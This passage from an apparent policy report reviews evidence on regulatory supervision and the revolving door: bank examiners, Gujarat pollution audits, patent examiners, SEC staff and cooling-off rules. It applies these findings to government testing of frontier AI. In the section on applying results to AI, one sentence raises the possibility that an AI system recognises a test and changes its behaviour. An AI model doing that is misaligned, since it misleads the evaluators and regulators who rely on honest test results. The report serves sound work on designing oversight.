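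The move left the district with fewer and less experienced examiners. In the 1984 fiscal year, trainees made up 43 per cent of the district's examiners, against 22 per cent nationally. Kandrac and Schlusche measured what happened when a whole supervision department collapsed, so their results cannot show how much of the damage a few experts could have prevented.

### Busier and stricter bank supervisors

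*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies ordinary differences in how much attention supervisors give banks, rather than the rare case of an agency losing nearly all its supervisors at once. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into twelve districts. Its records of staff time show that examiners spend more hours on the largest few banks in each district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank therefore gets more attention if the other banks in its district are small than if they are very large. The study matches banks that rank among the largest in their district with similar banks that rank lower in other districts.

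The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 per cent fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were steadier. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with 9 to 10 per cent less volatile earnings, which made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The difference was larger in downturns, when bank failures do the most harm. The closely watched banks did not earn less or grow significantly more slowly, so the extra safety seems to have cost them little.

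Hirtle and colleagues cannot say how the extra hours produced these results. They suggest that supervisors may support a bank's risk managers in arguments with its business managers, push the bank to invest in better data, or pass on good practice from other banks. They also did not observe the quality of supervision, which could explain part of the finding if examiners achieved more per hour in districts with smaller banks. A big bank in a small district might also have advantages, such as weaker competition, that the matching missed. All five researchers on these two studies worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works. The placebo tests and matched samples give some protection against biased analysis.

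Granja and Leuz (2022), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied a change in how strictly American thrifts were supervised. In July 2011 the United States abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, partly because many people blamed its leniency for the failures of large lenders such as Washington Mutual and IndyMac. All its thrifts, whatever their condition, had to move to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They made up about a tenth of all American deposit-taking institutions.

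The new supervisors were tougher. Under them, thrifts became more likely to recognise losses on their loans, and more directors and executives left. Thrifts' formal agreements with supervisors more often required better systems for rating risk, closer monitoring of collateral, or a review of whether senior managers were qualified.

Under strict supervision, former thrift-office banks increased their small-business lending by about 10 per cent relative to other banks in the same county and year, with no sign of higher credit risk. The increase was concentrated in banks with above-average capital and in those that had replaced directors or executives or adopted formal risk models. Banks with less capital cut this lending. Critics of strict supervision would expect that, since a bank that admits losses has less capital to lend against. Granja and Leuz conclude that the new supervisors had pushed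 thrifts to manage risk better, which let them lend safely to borrowers who are hard to assess. But the researchers had no data on individual borrowers, so part of the increase may reflect changes in who wanted to borrow.

Thrifts moved less into small-business lending in areas where the new agencies' field offices already supervised banks with many home loans. Supervisors apparently steered thrifts towards the kind of bank they knew. An official's background can therefore shape what a regulator demands even when no company is lobbying for it, much as in Kwak's idea of cultural capture.

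### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The Pollution Control Board of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, regulates about 20,000 plants. India's pollution limits are strict, but many plants exceed them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the board that tested whether more inspections would help. The board inspected a randomly chosen group of polluting plants more often and a control group as usual. It had to assign the extra visits at random, so its staff could not send them to the plants they suspected most.

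The treated plants were twice as likely as the control plants to be inspected and twice as likely to be cited for a violation, so the programme succeeded by the usual measures of an agency's activity. But the board was no more likely to penalise the treated plants, and their compliance rose only slightly.

The board could impose penalties and often did, but mainly on extreme violators. It followed up the extra inspections just as it did ordinary ones. *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion* suggests that the extra visits achieved little because they were poorly targeted. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Random visits mostly reached plants whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty.

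Duflo and colleagues measured the effect of this targeting with a model of a regulator that sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. In their simulations, an inspection that the board assigned itself reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

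This figure is estimated from the model rather than measured directly, and it depends on the assumption that the board uses its discretion to cut pollution. If officials had steered inspectors away from well-connected plants, a regulator with less discretion might have done better than the model implies. Kang and Silveira examined a similar concern in a study of water-pollution penalties in California. They found that most of the variation in penalties for similar violations reflected differences in polluters' compliance costs, and little reflected regulators' own preferences. In their model, removing discretion raised enforcement costs and reduced compliance among the polluters that did the most harm.

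The Gujarat board's expertise included a useful sense of which plants were likely to be dirty. But Duflo and colleagues found that it lacked reliable information on how much plants polluted, and their simulations suggest that better monitoring technology would greatly increase abatement.

Random inspections can be more effective than they were in Gujarat. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found that randomly assigned inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9 per cent over the following five years. The paper also used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from a visit, and estimated that inspecting those instead would avert 66 per cent more injuries at inspected workplaces at no extra cost. A statistical model could therefore probably have improved on the agency's existing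 choices, although officials' judgement in Gujarat did better than random selection.

Losing inspectors did great damage in the ninth district, while adding inspections did little in Gujarat, most likely because the two regulators started with different levels of inspection. The first few supervisors can visit the worst firms and make the rest expect a visit. When a regulator already inspects the worst plants up to ten times a year, extra random visits find mostly lesser problems. An agency with almost no staff should therefore gain more from each recruit than one that needs better information about where to send the staff it has.

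### Changing who chose and paid the auditors

Gujarat also requires many of its dirtiest plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Under the system that began in 1996, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this arrangement, run alongside the one on inspections.

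The auditors were qualified. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the board recertified teams every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, some auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

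The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers put 233 of them into a reformed system for two years and left the rest as they were. The reform had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit
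- engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat readings, or "backchecks", with 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half and 40,000 or 35,000 for the others

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of control plants, which were still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of control plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the solid particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have invented figures that showed compliance without looking too good to be true. Across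 all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

The reform cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. It also reduced the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70 per cent. Some cheating remained. Of the particulate readings from reformed plants, 39 per cent fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the matching backchecks.

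Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. A narrower test, which compared each firm's readings with the backchecks, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The firms' technical ability was presumably the same in both settings, so their incentives must account for most of the difference.

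The treated plants also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The board reserves its harshest penalties for extreme violators, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity at least once at about a tenth of the plants.

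The reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The changes probably also depended on one another. Without random assignment, a plant could have looked for a lenient auditor, and without backchecks, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the board responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

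Under the old system, an auditor known for leniency could expect more work from the same plant and others, much as lenient officials attract job offers in De Chiara and Schwarz's model of the revolving door. Scientific training did not protect auditors from this incentive and may have helped them choose believable figures. In terms of the worked example, the reform reduced the auditors' bias without changing their expertise, and pollution still fell.

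### What the studies leave open about skill

The studies changed different aspects of oversight, and most changed more than one at once.

| Study | What changed | What changed with it or went unmeasured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Headcount | Experience also fell | Risky assets up by about 7 points at the peak |
| Hirtle and colleagues | Hours of attention | Quality of supervision | Bad loans 15–25% lower |
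| Granja and Leuz | Strictness | New staff, methods and preferences | More losses recognised; small-business lending up about 10% |
| Duflo and colleagues, inspections | Number of visits, without targeting | Other uses of officials' discretion | Compliance up only slightly |
| Duflo and colleagues, auditors | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor | Separate effect of each part | False compliance reports down about 80%; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |

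None of these experiments changed how much examiners knew about the technology while keeping staff numbers, powers and incentives constant. The auditor experiment comes closest to the reverse, because it changed incentives but not skill. It shows that skilled people can produce useless information, but not that unskilled people could have produced good information under the reformed system. The backchecks worked only because the engineering colleges that did them also knew how to sample chimney smoke and waste water.

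The results of the banking studies are hard to explain unless competence mattered, because a supervisor who could not read a loan book would be easy to reassure. A larger share of the thrift examiners who did only routine checks had stayed than of the supervisors, yet risky lending still rose. The people who left in 1983 had both the knowledge to judge a loan and the standing to confront a board of directors. Losing only one of these might have done less damage, or just as much.

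### How far the results apply to frontier AI

All these regulators knew roughly what to measure. A pollution inspector looks for a concentration above the legal limit, and a bank examiner looks for loans that borrowers are not repaying. The backchecks in Gujarat relied on a clear measure of this kind, so that two competent teams sampling the same chimney a few days apart should get similar results. But when competent, honest teams test whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, their results may differ because they spent different amounts of time or gave the model different tools. Paying evaluators to match a second team would then reward them for using its methods, even if other methods were better at finding the danger.

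Some facts about AI companies are more like pollution readings, because a second team could check them. These include how much computing power a training run used, whether the company ran the tests it promised, and whether it reported every result or only the reassuring ones. Random checks of an evaluator's work should make reporting on these facts more honest, much as they did in Gujarat, provided the company keeps records it cannot easily alter.

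An outside evaluator that depends on an AI company for contracts has a reason to avoid alarming findings, just as an auditor does when the firm it audits chooses and pays it. Proposals to license private evaluators would need to address this. A regulator could assign evaluators itself and pay them from a common fund. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where more than thirty audit firms took part in each year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and some may lack the staff or security clearance for a given task. But even with three or four candidates, a company would have less power over the report if it could not pick its own evaluator.

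Measurement also fails if the company controls what the inspector sees. *Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Pande and Ryan, 2023) describes research by Paulina Oliva on exhaust tests in Mexico City. Testing centres tested clean "donor" cars and recorded the results as those of dirty ones, and Oliva estimated that about 10 per cent of tests on cars at least ten years old were fraudulent. An AI company could similarly submit a more cautious version of a model than the one it uses itself. Gujarat's auditors also scheduled their visits in advance, which let plants switch on their pollution controls for the day. An AI system that recognises a test could change its behaviour without anyone at the company arranging it.

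Better instruments can take years to build even when the science is settled. Pande and Ryan helped design a market in permits for particulate pollution in Surat and tested it in a randomised trial of 342 plants. Emissions at the participating plants were 20 to 30 per cent lower than at the others. The researchers and officials proposed the market in 2010, but trading began only in 2019 because they first needed standards for continuous monitors, a national mandate and the monitors themselves. If AI regulators need comparable instruments before they can enforce precise limits, they should not expect to have them within one or two generations of models.

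Only a few companies train frontier models, so their regulators can learn less from comparison. The Gujarat board could learn which kinds of plant tended to be dirty because it dealt with thousands of them, and bank supervisors could carry good practice from one bank to the next. Regulators of frontier AI also have less need to choose among companies, since a modest office could watch all of them. It is harder to choose which model, which internal use and which part of a long safety case to examine within each company. An official who has worked at such a company may be much better at this than one who has not. The Gujarat inspection results suggest that such knowledge can multiply the value of a small staff, even if it comes with some of the company's assumptions.

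The results also depended on penalties. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced pollution because they could lose their electricity after an honest report, and thrift supervisors could press directors into a formal agreement. Where testing is voluntary, as in the United States, more honest evaluators would inform the government but would not necessarily change what a company does.

The ninth district recovered because it could borrow 250 trained people from the other eleven districts. A government whose AI testing office lost its staff could ask a foreign counterpart for help, but the largest pool of qualified replacements works for the companies under review. Losing experienced staff is therefore more dangerous in AI than it was in banking, so a regulator has good reason to keep more specialists than it needs in an ordinary year.

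## What career records show about the revolving door

Economists have used officials' career records to test the conflicting predictions about the revolving door. If officials go easy on companies that might hire them, their decisions should favour their later employers over other firms, especially when those employers are recruiting. If officials instead work harder and learn complicated rules to become more employable, as Che's model allows, those who leave for industry should have been stricter than colleagues who stayed, and companies should hire more of them when regulation is demanding.

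Both predictions can hold for the same official, who may impress a whole industry with tough, careful work and still do a favour for the one firm they hope to join. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes a study by Elisabeth Kempf that found both patterns among 245 analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. Studies that only compare people who leave with those who stay can therefore miss favours to individual employers.

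### Patent examiners and their future employers

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Most inventors hire a specialist, usually at a law firm, to write and argue their application, and these firms like to recruit former examiners. After two years an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

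*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matches just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who judged them and the firms that filed them. It uses the official register of patent practitioners to identify which examiners later joined which firms. The examiners who moved had handled 7 per cent of the applications.

Overall, 63 per cent of applications succeeded. Examiners who later joined a firm were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to approve that firm's applications than those of other firms, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 per cent. Their overall approval rate was also 4 or 5 percentage points higher than that of colleagues who stayed, but Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to interpret this higher rate as capture.

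Examiners can't know which firm will have a vacancy, so one who wants a job has reason to please several. Tabakovic and Wollmann could not observe where examiners hoped to work, so they looked at other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. They chose location because surveys show that it matters greatly to people choosing between similar jobs. In the most demanding comparison, examiners were 5 percentage points more likely to approve these firms' applications, more than half the effect for the employer itself.

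Some examiners are more lenient and some firms file better applications, which could produce these patterns without any favouritism. To account for this, Tabakovic and Wollmann compared decisions made by the same examiner, and decisions on applications from the same firm. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within narrow technical units, so examiners could not simply pick easy applications from favoured firms.

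An examiner might also come to admire a firm that sent good applications, and later apply for a job there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had gone to college, which was settled before they joined the office. Examiners who left tended to find jobs near their old college, and while in office they had approved more applications from firms near it. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such preference, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

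The leniency also varied with the job market, although an examiner's honest opinion of a firm should not depend on the national economy. The effect for later employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 in strong years.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents than other patents did. Citations are a common though rough measure of a patent's quality, so this is evidence against the explanation that these firms simply filed better applications. Their patents were also broader. Examination usually adds about 65 words of qualifications to a patent's shortest independent claim, which narrows what the owner can control, but examiners added 12 to 14 fewer words for firms that later hired them.

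The fall in citations is larger than the extra approvals can explain. On Tabakovic and Wollmann's figures, the extra approvals made up 11 to 15 per cent of the patents that future employers received. Even if nobody had cited these patents, average citations per patent would have fallen by no more than 15 per cent. The estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference may be due to chance. Or these examiners may have received weaker applications from their future employers, in which case the approval figures understate their leniency.

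This can happen without a secret deal, because an examiner may just want to avoid annoying someone they will soon ask for a job. The law firm sees the examiner's name at the top of each decision, and overworked supervisors approve most decisions without much checking. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann write that the pay gap between examiners and patent practitioners is fairly narrow, so the problem is probably worse at many other regulators. This is worrying for AI, where the pay gap is much wider.

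But the patents granted by examiners who left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations overall than those granted by colleagues who stayed, so the leavers were not worse at their jobs in general. An office that drove such people away would reduce favouritism but also lose some of its better examiners.

### Strict officials who still found industry jobs

Studies of financial regulators mostly support the more optimistic prediction. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later left for private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC. The researchers judged how aggressive each lawyer was by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case led to criminal proceedings, and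 whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

Lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages than other lawyers in cases that involved damages, but did not differ on the other two measures. The contrast was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, which apparently want people who were good at prosecuting such clients. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation in this work, rather than one of middling specialisation, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages and about a 7 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

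There were some signs of leniency among lawyers who joined specialist firms. Those who worked in Washington, or whose new firm employed many former SEC staff, had been weaker enforcers on some measures. A more serious problem is that deHaan and colleagues could observe only cases in which the SEC had filed civil charges. The easiest favour an official can do is to drop an investigation before that point, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated but never charged. The researchers looked separately at cases with heavy media coverage, where lawyers probably had less freedom to avoid filing charges and any leniency was more likely to come later. They found no sign of it, but this is only indirect evidence that lawyers were not dropping other cases as favours.

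In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators, and compared their moves with the number of severe enforcement orders each agency issued in each state and year. When and where an agency was stricter, slightly more officials left for the private sector and many more people joined the agency. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer officials should have left. Lucca and colleagues think people enter government to learn demanding new rules and then sell that knowledge to banks, an explanation they call "regulatory schooling".

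They describe their test as somewhat naive because it tracks staff flows, not individual decisions. If a bank hired the one examiner who had spared it in a year when the agency was strict with everyone else, their data would not distinguish that from hiring a strict examiner. Enforcement also peaks when banks are in trouble and most need help dealing with regulators.

The CVs also show that agencies struggle to keep able staff. The median stay was six years, and officials with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than others. About 88 per cent of those who joined in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with only about 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later.

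What regulators do after they leave also bears on why firms hire them. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied financial firms that hired former officials as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after such a hire, the firm-specific part of a firm's share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average. Firms also relied less on debt and paid smaller dividends. Neither change followed when firms hired executives with no regulatory experience, or officials from agencies that did not regulate them.

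Shive and Forster found little evidence of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire, so they conclude that any trading of favours is "not flagrant". But they could see only public enforcement. A firm may also hire a former regulator because its supervisors have already told it to take less risk, in which case the hire reflects safer management rather than causing it. The study is good evidence that firms value regulatory expertise, but it provides little evidence of how strict the former regulators had been in office.

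### Officials who came from industry

Most research concerns where officials work after they leave government, but an AI testing office that recruits from the laboratories also has to consider where they worked before. deHaan and colleagues had data on earlier careers for a smaller group of SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference between those who had come from private law firms and the rest.

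A much larger study of SEC accountants did find a difference. Public companies must publish accounts checked by an outside auditor, and SEC staff review those accounts for errors. Most of the reviewers once worked for one of the "Big Four" auditing firms. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) obtained the employment histories of more than 250 reviewers and examined over 19,000 reviews to see whether reviewers were less strict with companies whose auditor was their former employer.

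The study measured this using accounts that companies later had to correct, so there was a known error to find. Review teams that included someone from the company's auditor were about 30 per cent less likely to catch it. These reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong, and were less likely to persuade the company to make a correction when they did ask. In raw terms, teams with a connected reviewer flagged 16 to 19 per cent of errors and other teams flagged 32 per cent, according to *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, the McCombs School of Business' account of the published version.

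The reviewers had no obvious reason to do this deliberately, since they were judging their old firm's clients and not the firm directly. Toynbee suspects the effect is subconscious. It was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC, and weaker among people who had held another job between the auditing firm and the SEC. This looks like the cultural capture Kwak describes.

The SEC did not assign reviewers at random, so connected reviewers may have received harder cases. About 76 per cent of the reviewers had worked for a Big Four firm, so many of the more successful teams must also have included former auditors from other firms. The study therefore supports keeping reviewers away from their old employer's clients, but not a ban on hiring from industry. It cannot show whether people with no auditing background would have found more errors or fewer.

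The rates above are for whole teams, so having colleagues on the team was not enough to correct the problem. An AI office should therefore not assume that a company's former employee can safely help test that company's models as long as other people are on the team. The effect could also be stronger in an AI office, because someone who has left an AI company may still own shares in it.

### Evidence from the whole federal government

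Emery and Faccio traced the careers of about 420,000 people in top corporate jobs at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms employed at least one person who had worked at one of 187 US executive agencies. Firms appointed more former officials from an agency when its rules for their industry became more restrictive.

Emery and Faccio also examined government contracts. After a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 per cent higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. Its chance was already 75 per cent higher in the year before the appointment, which could mean that officials had rewarded a future employer or that the firm hired the official to help carry out a contract it had just won. The pattern was no stronger for the most powerful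 officials, who could have done the biggest favours, so Emery and Faccio think expertise is more likely to be the main explanation.

In their account, expertise includes personal connections and knowing how to exploit the system, so it does not necessarily benefit the public. After appointing a former official, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases were 24 per cent larger. This happened mostly with simple contracts, which should need renegotiation least. The finding concerns contracts rather than rules, but it is relevant to AI companies that sell to the government that tests them.

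Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, studied the heads of 50 federal agencies. About 69 per cent had worked in the private sector before taking charge, and 64 per cent went there afterwards. Agencies issued 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year under leaders who had moved between the sectors than under other leaders. But rules issued under the leaders who had moved were 45 to 60 per cent more likely to be unusually complex, by measures such as length and the number of conditions. The added complexity fits Brezis's model, but people who know an industry well may also write longer rules because they have thought of more cases.

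### Why the studies disagree

Each method can detect some kinds of influence and not others.

| Study | Direction of move | Measure | Influence it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Into industry | Approvals for each firm | Favours that do not affect approvals or patents |
| deHaan and colleagues | Mainly into industry | Toughness after charges | Cases that officials never brought |
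| Lucca and colleagues | Both | Flows of staff | Favours to a single bank |
| Shive and Forster | Into industry | Firms' risk and public penalties | Private leniency before the move |
| Kubic and colleagues | From industry | Known errors caught | Errors that nobody ever found |
| Emery and Faccio | Into industry | Contracts won and their cost | Weaker rules or inspections |
| Duchin and Wang | Both | Rules and penalties per agency | Favours to a single firm |

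The revolving door's effect probably depends most on the kind of decision a regulator makes. A patent examiner makes many routine decisions mostly alone, and few people will notice one generous approval. An SEC lawyer argues a small number of cases in public against lawyers who may later want to hire them, so being tough shows off their skill, and a weak performance would be embarrassing.

The two kinds of employer also benefit from different decisions. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its client's application. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC is not the target of enforcement, and it gets more clients when enforcement is tough. Officials therefore have less reason to be lenient when they don't regulate their potential employers.

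AI testing seems closer to patent examination in these respects. A specialist who tests a frontier model may go on to work for the company that built it. Much of the work is confidential, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester stopped looking too soon. Publishing test results would bring testers' incentives closer to those of SEC lawyers, because testers could build a reputation by finding faults others had missed. An order to stop publishing, such as the one CAISI reportedly received, would remove that incentive.

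### Moves between AI companies and government

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, traced 27 former chief AI officers of US federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. Travis Hoppe, for example, was the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and now has the same title at a private firm, GroundVue, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small. Chief AI officers also mainly manage how their own agencies use AI, so their careers may not resemble those of officials who judge AI companies.

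The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence, published a much larger count. By August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior members of the Biden administration who had moved to the AI industry, including to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The group also counts chipmakers, lobbying groups, consulting firms with AI clients, and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI start-ups as part of the industry, so many of the 98 may never have dealt with frontier AI in either job.

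The count also has no baseline, because the researchers searched for officials who had joined AI companies and did not report what share of all senior officials did so, or how many joined banks or universities. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) calls the revolving door a tool for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts. That may be right, but a list of jobs cannot establish it without evidence that a decision changed.

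Some of these people also had little choice about leaving. Political appointees usually go when a new president takes office, and the government cut about 250,000 jobs in 2025. According to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, many recent AI recruits were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. An official who loses a job without warning is unlikely to have spent years doing favours for the next employer. But the new employer still gains the official's contacts and knowledge, which could be valuable if the official's party returns to power.

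People have moved in both directions between AI companies and the government testing institutes. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and later founded a non-profit research group before he became head of AI safety at the US institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute as research director. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, later joined Anthropic. These moves show that the institutes can attract people with first-hand knowledge and that companies value experience at the institutes, but they are not evidence that anyone softened a test.

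To find such evidence, researchers would need to know who tested each model, how thoroughly, and what they reported. They could then check whether testers treated past or future employers differently, as Kubic and colleagues did for auditors. The institutes have tested too few models for a statistical study on the scale of the patent research, and short tenures make such a study harder still. Chris Fall, for example, left the US centre after only three months in charge (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). An office that wanted to detect favouritism would have to start keeping such records now.

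### Cooling-off periods and hiring bans

A cooling-off period temporarily limits what people may do after they move between government and industry. Senior US federal officials, for instance, may take a job with a new employer but may not contact their former agency on its behalf for one year. The rule applies only to officials whose basic pay exceeds a set level. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses this pay threshold to study how much officials care about the restriction.

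A study of the pay of 22 million federal employees found that, in 35 agencies, an unusually large number earned just under the threshold that triggers post-employment restrictions. In those agencies, about 31 per cent of the staff whose pay could have crossed the threshold seem to have held it down, giving up $11,000 on average. Some turned down promotions. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. This is strong evidence that the prospect of a private job affects officials while they are still in government.

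The effect on regulation is less clear. Agencies with this clustering imposed 51 per cent fewer paperwork regulations than others, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues read as leniency. But those agencies differ from others in many ways, and less paperwork may be good for the public. Duchin and Wang made a somewhat fairer comparison, between leaders of the same agency, and found more rulemaking under those who had moved between the sectors. However, presidents may choose such leaders when they want an agency to be active.

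Other studies suggest that restricting the jobs officials can take after leaving office can make them stricter. Emery and Faccio cite research by Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva on American insurance commissioners, 38 per cent of whom joined the insurance industry after their terms. Those who did had been more lenient in office, and oversight was stricter where laws restricted such moves. Duchin and Wang cite an earlier version of the work by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, which found that SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions once they faced tighter limits on later jobs.

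A model built by Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggests that limits do very little to discourage good people from joining, which is the usual objection to them. In their model, abolishing the one-year rule would increase recruitment by only 0.1 per cent and leniency by 1.3 per cent. *Closing the Revolving Door*, Drexel LeBow's summary of another version of the research, puts the increase in leniency at almost 3 per cent and estimates that a tighter rule would reduce recruitment by 0.14 per cent.

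These estimates should not reassure anyone who wants to ban AI officials from joining AI companies, because they concern a mild limit on lobbying in a workforce where many people never plan to leave. A machine-learning researcher who could not return to a frontier company would give up much of their profession. A ban covering only companies whose models the person had tested could be just as restrictive, since there are so few frontier companies that an experienced tester may have dealt with all of them. The patent research also suggests that such a ban would work only if it covered every likely employer, since examiners favoured firms that never hired them.

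A narrower limit on exit seems better, one that lets former officials join an AI company but not represent it to their old office for a year or two. Emery and Faccio found that firms gained no advantage in contracts from officials who had left government more than two years earlier, so a longer period might add little. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits should also depend on the agency and the new job. By that logic, an official who leaves to run safety tests would face fewer limits than one who leaves to lobby. Any rule should depend on people's duties, not their pay, or staff will again turn down promotions to avoid it.

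A lobbying limit does not stop officials from being lenient before they leave, so an office also needs to control which companies they work on. Officials should stop working on a company as soon as they begin to discuss a job there. The SEC seems to keep new reviewers away from their old firm's clients in their first year, when they have a 3 per cent chance of being assigned one, but the chance rises to 25 per cent in their second. The bias of people arriving from industry lasts for at least three years, so three years would be a more sensible minimum for keeping AI testers away from a former employer.

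Barring testers from examining a former employer's models would restrict an office much less than a ban on hiring from industry. Suppose an office has 24 testers, six from each of four companies. Under this rule, 18 people could still test each company's models. If 12 of the testers came from one company, only the other 12 could examine it, and the office would have to do so without the people who knew that company's systems best. People who have worked at several companies, as Burns and Irving have, would be even harder to assign. An office can reduce these problems by recruiting from a range of companies and universities, and by letting former employees explain how a company's systems work without letting them decide what to test or report.

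## Who supplies the evidence when rules are written

Even officials with no ties to industry need facts about the technology they regulate, and companies hold most of those facts. Companies can supply them publicly, in written comments on a proposed rule, or privately, in meetings and calls. Researchers know far more about the written comments, because US agencies publish most of them.

### How a US agency makes a rule

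An agency gathers technical information, drafts a proposal, and publishes it for anyone to comment on in writing. It considers the comments before issuing a final rule, which has the force of law. Levin (2025) explains in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* that about a decade ago the Supreme Court began treating the response to comments as a separate procedural duty. An agency that ignores an important objection therefore risks having a court set its rule aside.

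By the time the public sees a proposal, the agency has already made many of the main choices. Many departments restrict private contact with lobbyists after they publish a proposal, but no similar limits apply beforehand. Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, followed 133 interested parties through the early stages of 19 rules at seven transport-related agencies. Private conversations with officials sometimes changed what the agencies proposed, even after controlling for more open forms of participation. These conversations may also have led agencies to drop rules, which would leave no final text for researchers to study.

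Yackee's explanation is that officials at this stage lack technical data and do not know who will oppose them. A lobbyist can provide both kinds of information in a conversation and answer doubts on the spot. All 19 rules began with an optional early notice that asked the public for advice, so private contact may matter more for rules without such a notice.

### Too much information

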